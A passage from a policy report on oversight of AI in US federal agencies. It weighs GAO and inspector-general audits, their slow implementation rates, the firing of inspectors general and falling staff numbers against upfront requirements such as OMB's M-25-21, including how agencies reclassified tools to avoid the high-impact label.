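| What GAO asked for | Recommendations | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| A complete and accurate AI inventory | 15 | 0 |
| A plan to bring each AI use into line with the 2020 executive order's principles, or retire it | 10 | 0 |
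| A review of the agency's powers to regulate AI, and a plan for OMB | 4 | 1 |
| Government-wide tasks, such as guidance and workforce forecasts | 6 | 3 |

None of the four completed recommendations required a change to an AI system in use. The government's personnel office, OPM, completed two by listing programmes that rotate staff between agencies and recommending how to use them to spread AI expertise. The Transportation Department completed the third by sending OMB a plan about its regulatory powers, and a new executive order fulfilled the fourth.

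The ten recommendations in the second row could have done the most for safety, because they asked agencies to fix or retire AI that did not meet the government's principles. Nine of the agencies had agreed or taken no position, and Education had agreed with a condition, but all ten recommendations were still open.

Agencies had given GAO target dates for 15 of the 31 open recommendations, nearly all of them in late 2024 or January 2025. As of July 2025, GAO still counted only four as implemented. Missing paperwork may explain some of the delay. The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO it had carried out both of its recommendations, but sent no documents to prove it. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs did send their 2023 inventories, but GAO found that information was still missing.

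Since the last progress notes, OMB has changed the inventory form and agencies have published new inventories. An agency could have fixed the gaps GAO found in 2023 but created new ones. GAO would have to examine the new inventories to know, so following up on a recommendation about AI can take almost as much work as another small audit.

### What counts as implemented

GAO staff must verify and document an agency's action before they mark a recommendation as implemented, and a senior executive reviews each one they mark. GAO calls its implementation rate conservative because it gives no credit for partial work.

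The count of four out of 35 groups AI recommendations that are mostly complete with those that agencies have not started. For example, GAO had asked OMB to issue the AI guidance that Congress ordered in 2020. By May 2024, after M-24-10 came out, GAO judged that OMB had done most of what it asked but had not given agencies a template for their plans, so the recommendation stayed open.

GAO can also keep counting a recommendation as implemented after the improvement is gone. It had asked OMB to publish a roadmap for its AI policies. OMB disagreed because it thought President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already served that purpose. GAO accepted this in July 2024 and closed the recommendation. President Trump revoked the order six months later, but in July 2025 GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented. Without it, agencies have completed three of the audit's 35 recommendations.

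Revoking the order also weakened some of the promises agencies had made in response to the open recommendations. The Education Department had agreed to its recommendation only to the extent that the recommendation referred to the 2020 executive order as amended by Biden's. The Treasury had pointed to a plan it would publish within 180 days of M-24-10, which OMB has since replaced. Auditors who follow up on these promises now have to work out which still apply.

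An agency's agreement with a recommendation is a poor predictor of whether it will act on it. OMB disagreed with the roadmap recommendation, but GAO still credited it with carrying it out, while most of the agencies that agreed with their recommendations had finished none of them. Partial agreement is even harder to interpret. OPM partly agreed with a recommendation to prepare for hiring more AI staff. It estimated how many AI positions the government had and forecast how many it would need, but it did not set up or update a job category for them, so GAO kept the whole recommendation open.

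In earlier cases, such as Homeland Security's ratings of its IT projects, GAO closed a recommendation and later found much the same problem again. The implementation rate therefore includes some finished work that did not last, and it also leaves out useful work that agencies have not finished.

### Are the important recommendations harder?

A rate of 77 percent would be less impressive if agencies carried out the easy recommendations and left the important ones. GAO labels some open recommendations as priorities for the head of a department, for example because they could save a lot of money or end serious mismanagement. GAO reported that 46 percent of priority recommendations on IT management (32 of 69) were open in January 2025, compared with 25 percent of all IT recommendations.

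That gap exists partly because GAO picks its priority recommendations from those that agencies have not yet carried out, so an important recommendation that an agency follows at once may never be labeled a priority. The figures cannot show whether agencies are slower to act on recommendations because they are important.

Agencies are slow to carry out the recommendations that GAO labels as priorities. MeriTalk's *DoD Trails Fed Averages in Adopting Recommendations* reports that the Defense Department carried out 19 of 89 in the year to June 2024. Over roughly the next year it carried out 15 of 90, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). If it kept carrying out one in six of its open priorities each year, almost half of any set would still be open after four years.

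GAO sends personal letters about priority recommendations to the heads of most departments, 31 of them in 2025. NASA made no progress on its four priority recommendations in the year to August 2026, according to the political news service Legis1. One was to assess cybersecurity risks across the agency.

Agencies also differ in how often they act on recommendations. Legis1 reports that the Defense Department had carried out 67 percent of its five-year-old recommendations when GAO wrote to it in 2026, ten points below the government-wide rate. In late 2023, under the four-year measure, it was six points below. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies, had carried out 63 of its 108 recommendations (58 percent) by September 2024, according to GAO (2024), though that count mixes recommendations of different ages.

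The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have been slower than average to act on auditors' recommendations. They are also exempt from the AI inventory, and the public knows least about their AI. This complicates the case for replacing upfront requirements with audits.

### A duty to reply

The law requires an agency head to reply to GAO's recommendations, but no general law requires the agency to follow them. Congress has also made the reply requirement easier to meet. Until 2017, the reply had to describe the action the agency had taken. Congress then added "or planned", according to the amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, so an agency can now comply by describing a plan. In 2019, Congress extended the deadline for replying to the current 180 days.

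OMB's rules on audit follow-up are in Circular A-50. The 1982 version gave agencies at most six months after a final report to resolve its recommendations, which means deciding what to do about them. Carrying out those decisions can take longer. OMB's *M-25-01 Revised Circular A-50* (November 2024) made follow-up a shared responsibility of auditors and agency managers, and required each agency to set up processes for prompt corrective action.

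The *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019), which gave agencies more time to reply, also made their backlogs more visible by requiring them to list their open recommendations every year in the documents that justify their budget requests. The lists cover recommendations from GAO and inspectors general (IGs) that have been open for at least a year. When the law passed, it applied to the agencies of 70 of the 74 IGs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

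These reports could give the appropriations committees what they need to press a slow agency, but many have been vague. GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023) checked 24 large agencies and found that 16 both included the main required information and submitted it properly. Some agencies described a recommendation only as "open" or "in progress". One agency's list for the fiscal 2024 budget left out every recommendation issued after January 2021. *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), also found that few agencies fully complied.

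An agency can sometimes accept a GAO recommendation about an AI system without saying when it will finish the work. The law requires a timeline only if the agency itself decides that the recommendation has "clear budget implications", and then only as far as practicable. Replacing a computer system obviously affects the budget, but checking whether a fraud model flags people who have just moved house might cost very little, so the agency could leave out the date.

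GAO asked OMB to clarify the reporting rules and to encourage agencies to copy the best reports. OMB clarified the rules 13 months later, in July 2024. According to GAO, OMB had given no update on the second request by April 2026, nearly three years after GAO made it.

Congress has a backlog too. GAO has asked it to consider more than 1,150 changes since 2000, mostly to laws. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) lists 277 that were still open in April 2026, the oldest from 2001. Congress had fully dealt with 11 recommendations in the previous year. Auditors depend on Congress to press agencies, and its backlog is a reason to doubt that it would follow up on hundreds of findings about individual AI systems.

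### Inspectors general and their backlogs

GAO's rate leaves out recommendations from inspectors general, who carry out many of the audits of individual AI systems. The lists of open recommendations that agencies send with their budgets provide some of the missing data. At the end of September 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had 767 recommendations from GAO and its own inspector general that had been open for more than a year, according to its *FY 2025 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report*.

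A year earlier, HHS had a backlog of 782 recommendations. The drop of 15 doesn't show that the department was catching up. In fiscal 2025, 26 recommendations closed without HHS carrying them out, because it disagreed with them or because time or events had made them irrelevant. Another 52 had closed that way the year before. Meanwhile, newer recommendations joined the backlog as they passed the one-year mark. A backlog can therefore shrink because an agency has fixed its problems or because it has refused to act until the recommendations were closed.

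Most of the inspector general recommendations on AI described earlier are too new to appear in such a list. The tax auditors' recommendation that the IRS use examination results to improve its selection models was eight months old when they last listed it as open. The three recommendations on chat tools in veterans' health care were a month old. It won't be clear until about 2030 whether agencies act on these recommendations more often than on others.

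### Recommendations that outlast the model

Four or five years is a long time for an AI system. There is no good measure of how quickly agencies replace their models, but the inventories give a rough upper limit. Das and colleagues could match only 62 percent of the uses listed for 2024 (1,332 of 2,133) to an entry for 2025. At that rate, only about 15 percent would still be traceable after four years. The true turnover is probably much lower, because some of the missing uses had only changed names. But a vendor can also replace the model behind a tool without changing the tool's name or inventory entry.

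Rules on AI have changed faster than agencies usually carry out recommendations. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, and M-24-10 lasted about a year. OMB's first memorandum on buying AI, issued in September 2024, lasted just over six months, according to GAO's timeline. An agency that took the usual four years to carry out a recommendation based on one of these rules would finish long after the rule was no longer in force.

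How much a delay matters depends on what the auditor recommended. A recommendation to keep an inventory, train staff or test every model before launch is still useful after the agency replaces a model. Federal audits of AI have mostly found missing processes, so many of their recommendations will stay useful. But suppose an auditor recommends correcting how the fraud model treats people who have moved house. If the agency replaces the model every two years and takes four years to act, the faulty model will be gone before the agency corrects it, and its replacement may have other faults that nobody has looked for.

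The earlier worked example assumed that the agency repaired the model as soon as the audit found the problem, at the end of the third of five years. For irreversible harm spread over those years, the expected saving was $0.4 million. It falls to $0.2 million if the repair takes one year. If the repair takes two years, the audit saves nothing, although GAO could still count the recommendation as implemented.

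## Are the auditors independent and equipped enough to carry the load?

The delays described so far are for an auditor who is free to examine the system and has the staff to do it. If audits replaced upfront requirements, auditors would be the only people outside the agency checking the fraud model. Firing an inspector general (IG) or shrinking the IG's office would then remove most of the claimants' protection. The government has done both since January 2025.

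### The January 2025 removals

On 24 January 2025, President Trump fired the inspectors general (IGs) of 17 or 18 agencies (counts vary). Among the Cabinet departments, only the IGs at Justice and Homeland Security kept their jobs, according to Lawfare. The White House's two-sentence dismissal email cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

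The Inspector General Act lets a president remove an inspector general but requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. Trump gave neither when he fired more than a dozen of them. PBS's *Trump fires more than a dozen independent inspectors general at government agencies* quotes Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican senator, as saying that there might be good reason for the firings but that Congress needed to know it.

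Eight of the fired IGs sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had violated the Act, calling the violation "obvious," CBS News reported. But she refused to reinstate the IGs, because Trump could lawfully remove them again 30 days after notifying Congress.

The administration defends the removals by arguing that the Constitution gives the president control of the executive branch, so Congress cannot make him wait or explain himself before he dismisses an executive branch official. Reyes did not rule on that argument and paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from being fired at will, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning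 90-year-old ruling*.

That decision helps the administration but may not settle the IGs' case. The protections at issue in *Slaughter* limited the president's grounds for firing someone, while the Inspector General Act only requires him to tell Congress beforehand and give his reasons. In July 2026, Reyes set August deadlines for both sides to prepare their requests for a final ruling. Even if the IGs win, they are more likely to get back pay than their old jobs. In practice, the Act can delay the removal of an unwelcome auditor by about a month.

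### The replacements

The law requires presidents to choose IGs without regard to political affiliation, but some of the new IGs came from inside the administration. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reported that Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before Trump chose her to audit his department. She has since been elected head of the IGs' joint council, according to Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*. The council also depends on the White House. OMB withheld the council's funding for a time in October 2025, which took several IGs' websites offline.

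Yet Mason's office published the reports that criticised the department's use of chat tools in patient care, so a politically connected IG can evidently still produce a critical audit of AI. Executive Functions calls the common view that Trump has brought the IGs under his control "largely, but not entirely, correct", and puts much of the blame on Congress.

Audits that an IG decides not to start are harder to see. *Trump fired the watchdogs their replacements have a different mission*, a news article reposted by Rep. Huffman's office, reports that some of the new IGs have concentrated on alleged fraud in the states instead of on their own agencies. An IG who does this won't need to suppress a report on a faulty AI system, because the office won't have written one.

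By November 2026 the White House had sent the Senate nominations for six more replacements, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026). Dennis Kirk, the nominee for the Interior Department, co-wrote a chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. Kirk promised senators independent oversight, and the committee's Republican chairman called him well qualified.

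Acting IGs run some offices, and the law limits how long they may do so. In *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, GAO found in September 2026 that the Education Department's acting IG had used the title for four months after the permitted period ended. GAO reported a violation at the Commerce Department on the same day. By the end of that month, Education's office had a different acting head.

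### GAO's next leader

Trump could not fire the head of GAO, because only Congress can remove a Comptroller General. But Gene Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025, and the president nominates his successor. Orice W. Brown was Acting Comptroller General in September 2026, according to GAO.

Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, the deputy director for management at OMB, to lead GAO. A Senate committee approved him 8 to 7 along party lines on 1 December 2026 (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). The full Senate has not yet voted. One Republican senator, Thom Tillis, is keeping Ueland out of the grouped vote that the Senate plans for other nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*).

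The nomination creates a conflict of interest on AI. Ueland would move from OMB, which wrote M-25-21 and has been slow to act on several of GAO's recommendations, to GAO, which judges OMB's work. He told senators he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". Critics point out that his boss at OMB, Russell Vought, once said GAO "shouldn't exist".

Critics also object to how the White House chose him. Dodaro and another former head of GAO say the law requires a congressional commission to send the president at least three names, but the commission never met. In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party considers GAO's leadership partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". That would seriously weaken an auditor that can't fine anyone and relies on being believed.

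The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, agreed that GAO was objective, but said waste and fraud had worsened under its previous head. He blamed Congress for ignoring GAO's recommendations, which is also a reason not to rely on audits alone.

A partisan Comptroller General could not easily stop GAO from auditing AI, because Congress requests or requires almost all of GAO's work. From January 2027, committees under Democratic control can ask for more of these audits. But the Comptroller General decides whether to sue an agency that withholds records, and a 15-year term would keep Ueland in charge until about 2041.

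### Fewer auditors

GAO used the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal 2025. Its 2026 budget pays for 3,353, and its 2027 request would pay for 3,210, almost 10 percent fewer than in 2025. GAO plans to fill only its most critical vacancies, although it expected 36 percent of its senior executives and 20 percent of its supervisory analysts to be eligible to retire by the end of fiscal 2026. Unless Congress provided extra money, a large programme of AI audits would have to displace work that congressional committees had already requested.

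IG offices have shrunk faster. The average office in a Cabinet department lost 10 percent of its staff in the administration's first year, and the administration projects a further 9 percent cut, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. Federal IG offices lost about 16.6 percent of their staff between January 2025 and March 2026, a larger share than the government as a whole lost, according to a *Washington Post* investigation as summarized in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *U.S. Government Inspectors General Systematically Losing Independence Under Trump*.

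The offices are also publishing less. Katz and Alms reported that Cabinet departments' IGs issued 15 percent fewer audits in the first half of fiscal 2026 than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. The government shutdown that autumn may be part of the reason. It stopped the VA inspector general's chat-tool review for more than three weeks, about 12 percent of those six months. If other offices lost as much time, the shutdown could account for most of the drop. But the staff cuts will continue, so output may not recover.

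### How many AI systems could they examine?

No official count of federal AI audits seems to exist, but at least seven came out between January and October 2026. GAO audited AI at the IRS, AI purchasing, AI in small-business contracting and the Defense Department's Responsible AI work. Inspectors general reported on the Agriculture Department's AI, Veterans Affairs' chat tools and the IRS chatbot.

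Most of these audits looked at policies and records covering many uses. Only the last two focused on specific systems. Auditors examined three systems in those two audits and measured errors in just one of the three.

Seven is surely too low, since some audits attract little attention. A generous guess is 30 a year, each examining two systems closely, or 60 systems. For comparison, agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilots. The number of deployed high-impact uses was about 227, judging from Das and colleagues' figure that 102 blank answers made up 44.9 percent of them. The table shows how long auditors would take to examine every system once:

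| Systems examined closely each year | All 3,611 listed uses | 1,818 deployed or in pilots | About 227 deployed and high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the seven known audits) | About 1,200 years | About 600 years | 76 years |
| 60 (30 audits of two systems each) | 60 years | 30 years | Just under 4 years |

The last figure is the best case for auditors. If they examined 60 systems a year, all of them high-impact, they would audit most models with a five-year life. But they would have to ignore all other AI, and an agency could avoid an audit by deciding that its fraud model was not high-impact. A four-year cycle is also slow for a model that stops honest people's payments. Auditors would need about 114 such audits a year to examine every high-impact system annually. GAO publishes hundreds of reports and other products a year, but they cover the whole government.

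Auditors can cover far more systems if they only check paperwork. The Agriculture Department's inspectors reviewed 82 uses in one inspection, and 44 inspections of that size would cover the entire inventory. But this works only where an upfront requirement has produced the paperwork.

### Can auditors get inside the model?

To measure the fraud model's errors, an auditor has to run test claims through it or recheck a sample of its past decisions. Rechecking requires a log of those decisions and, if the vendor has updated the model since launch, a record of which version made each one. To explain the errors, she may also need the training data. She can demand all of this from the agency if it built the model, but if a vendor runs the model, the agency may have only the model's answers.

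Federal law gives GAO some access to vendors' records. Most contracts that agencies negotiate, rather than award by sealed bid, must let GAO examine records that directly pertain to the contract and involve transactions under it. This clearly covers invoices, and probably test results that the vendor prepared for the agency. It is much less clear that it covers a model that the vendor trained years earlier and sells to many customers. The vendor also doesn't have to create records for GAO that it would not normally keep. An IG can subpoena a vendor's documents, but can't use a subpoena to get logs that were never saved.

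An agency can solve much of this problem if, before signing, it makes sure the contract requires the vendor to keep logs, announce new versions and give auditors a way to test the model. Otherwise it may end up like the Dutch agency that did not know which variables its passport photo check used. Good access for auditors therefore depends partly on an upfront requirement about contracts.

Auditors also need the skill to use whatever access they get, and there is little public evidence about whether they have it. GAO has specialist teams for technology assessment and analytics, for IT and cybersecurity, and for research methods. The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general has employees who develop AI tools and have attended AI training, according to the office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025). That two-page strategy covers the office's own use of AI and describes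 no team or facility for testing the department's models. Auditors may have more skill than their reports suggest, because many of the requests they receive are about policies, which they can review without testing anything.

### Auditors who use AI

Auditors could make up for some of the lost staff by using AI. By September 2025, VA OIG was using it to transcribe and summarise recorded meetings and interviews, including for audits, and was developing a chatbot to help staff find the rules that apply. Its employees test new tools on public data before authorised staff use them on the department's data. The office has shared its AI guidance with other IGs, so smaller offices do not have to start from nothing.

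AI would be most useful for work that auditors now skip because it takes too long. It could compare this year's inventory with last year's, or search thousands of contracts for AI that nobody reported. It could also run a very large number of test conversations with a chatbot like the one at the IRS, which auditors tested by entering 53 search terms by hand.

The effect on the number of audits would be smaller. Suppose that reading documents takes a third of the staff time in an audit, and that AI removes nine-tenths of that work. Each audit then needs 30 percent less staff time, so the staff who used to complete 30 audits a year can complete about 43. If the staff shrinks by 10 percent, the number falls to about 39. At two systems per audit, auditors could examine every deployed high-impact system in about three years instead of four. (These proportions are invented, and an office that used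 AI for analysis and drafting as well might do better.)

AI can't supply evidence that an agency never kept, such as a record of which clinical notes a chat tool wrote. Auditors also have to avoid relying on the system they are checking. Inspectors used Copilot Chat while reviewing it. If they had asked it to look for mistakes in the clinical notes it had helped write, it might well have missed the same mistakes again.

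## Do upfront requirements do better?

Even on generous assumptions, auditors would need three or four years to examine every high-impact AI system that federal agencies have deployed. An upfront requirement can cover all of them on the same day. M-25-21 set a single deadline of 3 April 2026 for agencies to document their safeguards for high-impact AI or stop using it.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. Agencies began publishing those inventories in January 2026, just over two months before the deadline. M-24-10 had already imposed similar requirements in March 2024.

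### Who was ready on 3 April

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The article describes the results at 15 of them:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 | Gaps and changes |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Documented safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses | Moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
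| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use | Paused or discontinued uses that fell short, but did not say how many |
| NASA | Reported compliance, with one high-impact use | Had not finished its monitoring plan or independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot and kept two other uses | Gave no information on appeals for those two |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Still working on its one deployed high-impact use | Moved a records system out of the high-impact category |
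| Energy | No longer listed its two deployed high-impact uses as such | Moved both out of the category |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use | Did not list risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses | — |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update | — |

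VA made the most visible progress. The uses it had documented or withdrawn by April were presumably the 94 whose potential impacts it had left blank in January. They included tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. If nothing had changed at other agencies, VA's update would have cut the share of deployed high-impact uses with no stated impacts from 45 percent to about 4 percent.

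VA seems to have responded faster to the deadline than to GAO's 2023 recommendation to complete its inventory, which was still open 19 months later. But VA may have had some of the safeguards all along. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said that VA had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025. She thought VA might be taking the same care but choosing to reveal less, in which case the deadline improved the paperwork more than the protection of patients.

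Agencies also withdrew several systems around the time of the deadline, which audits have seldom led them to do. Energy and EPA, however, kept their tools and removed the high-impact label. Energy's two reclassified uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The new label may be correct, since most work with a general office assistant does not decide anyone's rights, but an approaching deadline also gives an agency an obvious reason to reclassify.

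### The agencies that were late

Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had more than 50 high-impact uses and had filled in most of the safeguard information. It had also retired three high-impact tools.

One of these was Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. Das and colleagues found that the department changed its account of the tool before it was retired. The 2024 entry described a process for contesting an outcome, but according to the 2025 entry, the law precluded an appeal. The 2025 entry also no longer listed bias as a risk.

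ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool about six months after first using it. This appears to be the tool whose January entry included a promise to identify its potential impacts later. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions, so we can't tell whether the deadline led to any of these retirements.

Some of the other changes removed information. Customs and Border Protection took a mobile identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. ICE changed a licence-plate tool's status from deployed back to pilot and deleted its safeguard entries, which had all been marked "in-progress". The tool had been operating since September 2025, and the inventory contained no explanation of how the tool qualified for the exemption for limited pilots.

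The update also showed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. The January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

Immigration agents were already using Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, in January, although, according to FedScoop, ICE had not completed the app's impact assessment. They were still using it when the April deadline passed. Neither the inspector general's earlier audit nor the upfront requirement stopped its use.

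The Justice Department was even slower. Before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine deployed high-impact AI uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. By August, the department had not posted an update. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the bureau had approved 139 AI uses, compared with 50 in its public inventory. The FBI says a review board tests each use and the new ones will appear in the next annual inventory. The bureau may therefore be doing much of what M-25-21 requires, but the public cannot check this.

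The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had little to document because it had classified almost none of its AI uses as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* counted two such uses among nearly 450, and neither was deployed. The high-impact share was 23 percent at Homeland Security, 36 percent at Justice and 59 percent at Veterans Affairs.

One HHS tool processes reports about the safety of migrant children who have left the department's care. In 2024, HHS said the tool would recommend which reports staff should look at first, and labelled it safety-impacting. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and HHS decided that this use was not high-impact. The requirement may have led to a safer design if HHS stopped the tool from ranking reports, but it made the inventory less accurate if HHS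 changed only the description.

### Why agencies rarely use waivers

FedScoop's April check found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had one, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The waiver excused the tool from independent review, but the department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver.

The lack of waivers could mean that the safeguards seldom get in the way of critical work. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) notes that the Labor Department and the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, did not expect to need any. The supervision agency had not finished writing its waiver policy.

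An agency can also avoid all the minimum practices by deciding that a tool's output is not "a principal basis" for a decision, which is easier than justifying a waiver every year. Offices in the same department have interpreted that phrase differently. Brookings found that ICE excluded uses from the high-impact category when their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept some uses in the category even though their output was not the sole basis.

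In August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, encouraged agencies to use a narrower reading in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM considers most AI for evaluating applicants not to be high-impact. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the evidence and the AI's logic supplies the real justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, replied that a tool could summarise and recommend candidates, greatly affect who gets the job, and still avoid every safeguard.

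OPM's argument depends on officials having time for an independent review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, said in October that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work alone only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and good risk management. Rojas was talking about AI tasks in general, but if hiring officials are equally short of time, many will accept the AI's ranking without much review. The tool would then be a principal basis for the decision, even if it is labeled otherwise.

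Friedler suggested a simpler test: whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. This would be harder to avoid but would cover many harmless search tools. An agency could reasonably apply it only if the safeguards for minor tools were light.

### Did agencies do what they wrote down?

A completed form can describe a thorough test or a promise to hold one. Das and colleagues found that many Justice entries gave the same answer to every question about safeguards, which was that the person responsible had relied on the department's AI governance practices. That answer doesn't show what anyone tested. Homeland Security's entry for a tool that assesses passengers was more informative because it listed false positives and bias as risks, but it left out who reviews a flagged traveller and how anyone would notice a missed threat.

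No one appears to have published an audit of whether VA carried out the practices it listed for its 90 uses. The Agriculture Department's inspectors found the minimum practices missing at their own department, but they finished their fieldwork in March, just before the deadline.

The closest example of a later check comes from the Small Business Administration, which had identified no high-impact uses in its inventory. In September 2026, its inspector general objected that the agency had not listed a tool it was piloting to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In January, the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a fraud-prevention pilot, and it expanded its work with the company in July.

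Managers told the inspector general that the tool was not high-impact, although it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general thought the tool met OMB's definition of high-impact. The agency accepted all six resulting recommendations, including one for a better way to identify high-impact uses. But it could carry out that recommendation and still decide that this tool is not high-impact.

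The upfront requirement failed here because the agency applied it to itself and reached the answer that suited it. An audit exposed the failure within about eight months of the contract. As with VA's chat tools, the inspector general relied on OMB's definition of high-impact AI.

### Earlier mandates in the United States and Canada

Agencies have become much better at producing the documents the White House asks for. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of mandatory AI plans. Only 5 of 40 agencies (12 percent) had published the plans that followed a 2019 executive order. Under M-24-10, 30 of 35 large agencies (86 percent) published a compliance plan or a statement about their use of AI. The groups of agencies differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. It probably helped that the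 White House applied pressure and that anyone could check a website for the plan.

The plans' contents were weaker. Of 42 agencies that filed plans, 25 reported developing internal guidance on generative AI, 14 said they had set up safeguards and oversight for it, and nine explained how the safeguards worked. Most publicly named chief AI officers also held another major post. In its April retrospective on the first year of M-25-21, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) also found "progress on paper, but gaps in practice", which it blamed partly on unclear requirements and shrinking resources.

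Canada has had a binding rule for longer. Since April 2020, every new automated decision system in the federal government has had to comply with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its algorithm and its likely effects. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists amendments in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2023 amendments widened the directive's scope and added measures on bias testing, and the 2025 amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability.

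These revisions show that a government can keep an upfront requirement for years and improve it, which the United States has not managed. They also show how much the original left out. Canada published its guide to the directive's required peer reviews only in January 2025, almost five years after the directive took effect.

Canada's timeline does not include how many departments complied or how many harmful systems the assessments stopped. When the government compiled its first AI register in 2025, it drew on access-to-information requests and answers to questions in parliament as well as the assessments, which suggests that the assessments alone did not give it a complete list.

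### What the requirements cost

Delay can make a worthwhile safeguard a bad bargain. The safeguard in the earlier worked example was worth $4 million to society. Suppose that each month of using the model is worth $1 million to the public, and that the model would otherwise have run for the same length of time but started sooner. If the safeguard adds two months before launch, its net value falls to $2 million. After four months it is worth nothing, and after six the public would have been better off without it. (These figures are also invented.)

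Nobody seems to have measured how long the minimum practices take. The best-documented delays come from older rules that apply to much more than AI. Brookings reports that agencies may wait six to nine months for Paperwork Reduction Act approval to run some surveys or collect other information from the public. Abolishing the minimum practices would not shorten that wait, which could slow the collection of user feedback, one of M-25-21's own safeguards.

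Security approvals are also poorly suited to AI. An authorization to operate follows an assessment at one point in time, and a major change typically triggers a new assessment. An agency that buys a frequently updated model must therefore either repeat the assessment or rely on one of an earlier version. Eric Ueland, the OMB official nominated to lead GAO, told a conference in April that slow purchasing and security processes often leave agencies with outdated technology.

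Rules about AI can become outdated or omit something important. In March 2026, GAO found that OMB's guidance did not fully address the main privacy risks of AI, as reported in MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*. An agency could follow all of the guidance and still handle people's data carelessly. GAO recommended that OMB identify the known privacy risks that agencies should cover, so this after-the-fact audit may improve an upfront requirement.

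Upfront requirements do their least visible harm when they keep agencies from launching useful tools. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argued that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. If that kept a short-staffed office from using a good tool to hire nurses, patients were among those harmed. OPM reminded agencies that the high-impact label does not forbid a use, so some of this harm may come from misunderstanding the rule.

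The requirements have not stopped adoption overall. Reported AI uses rose in 2025, though partly because of changes in how they were counted. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still in the pre-deployment or pilot stage. Pending approvals are probably holding up some of these, but others may lack money, skilled staff or evidence that they work.

### Lighter rules, a statute, or both

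Several Trump administration officials want fewer steps before agencies use AI. Besides Ueland and OPM's leaders, they include Jim O'Neill, who as deputy secretary of HHS complained that staff were "mired in paperwork and process", according to MedTech Dive. They did not propose abolishing every safeguard, and HHS's own strategy includes monitoring and risk protocols. But taken to its conclusion, their argument would have agencies follow existing law on matters such as privacy and discrimination, and correct other mistakes after launch.

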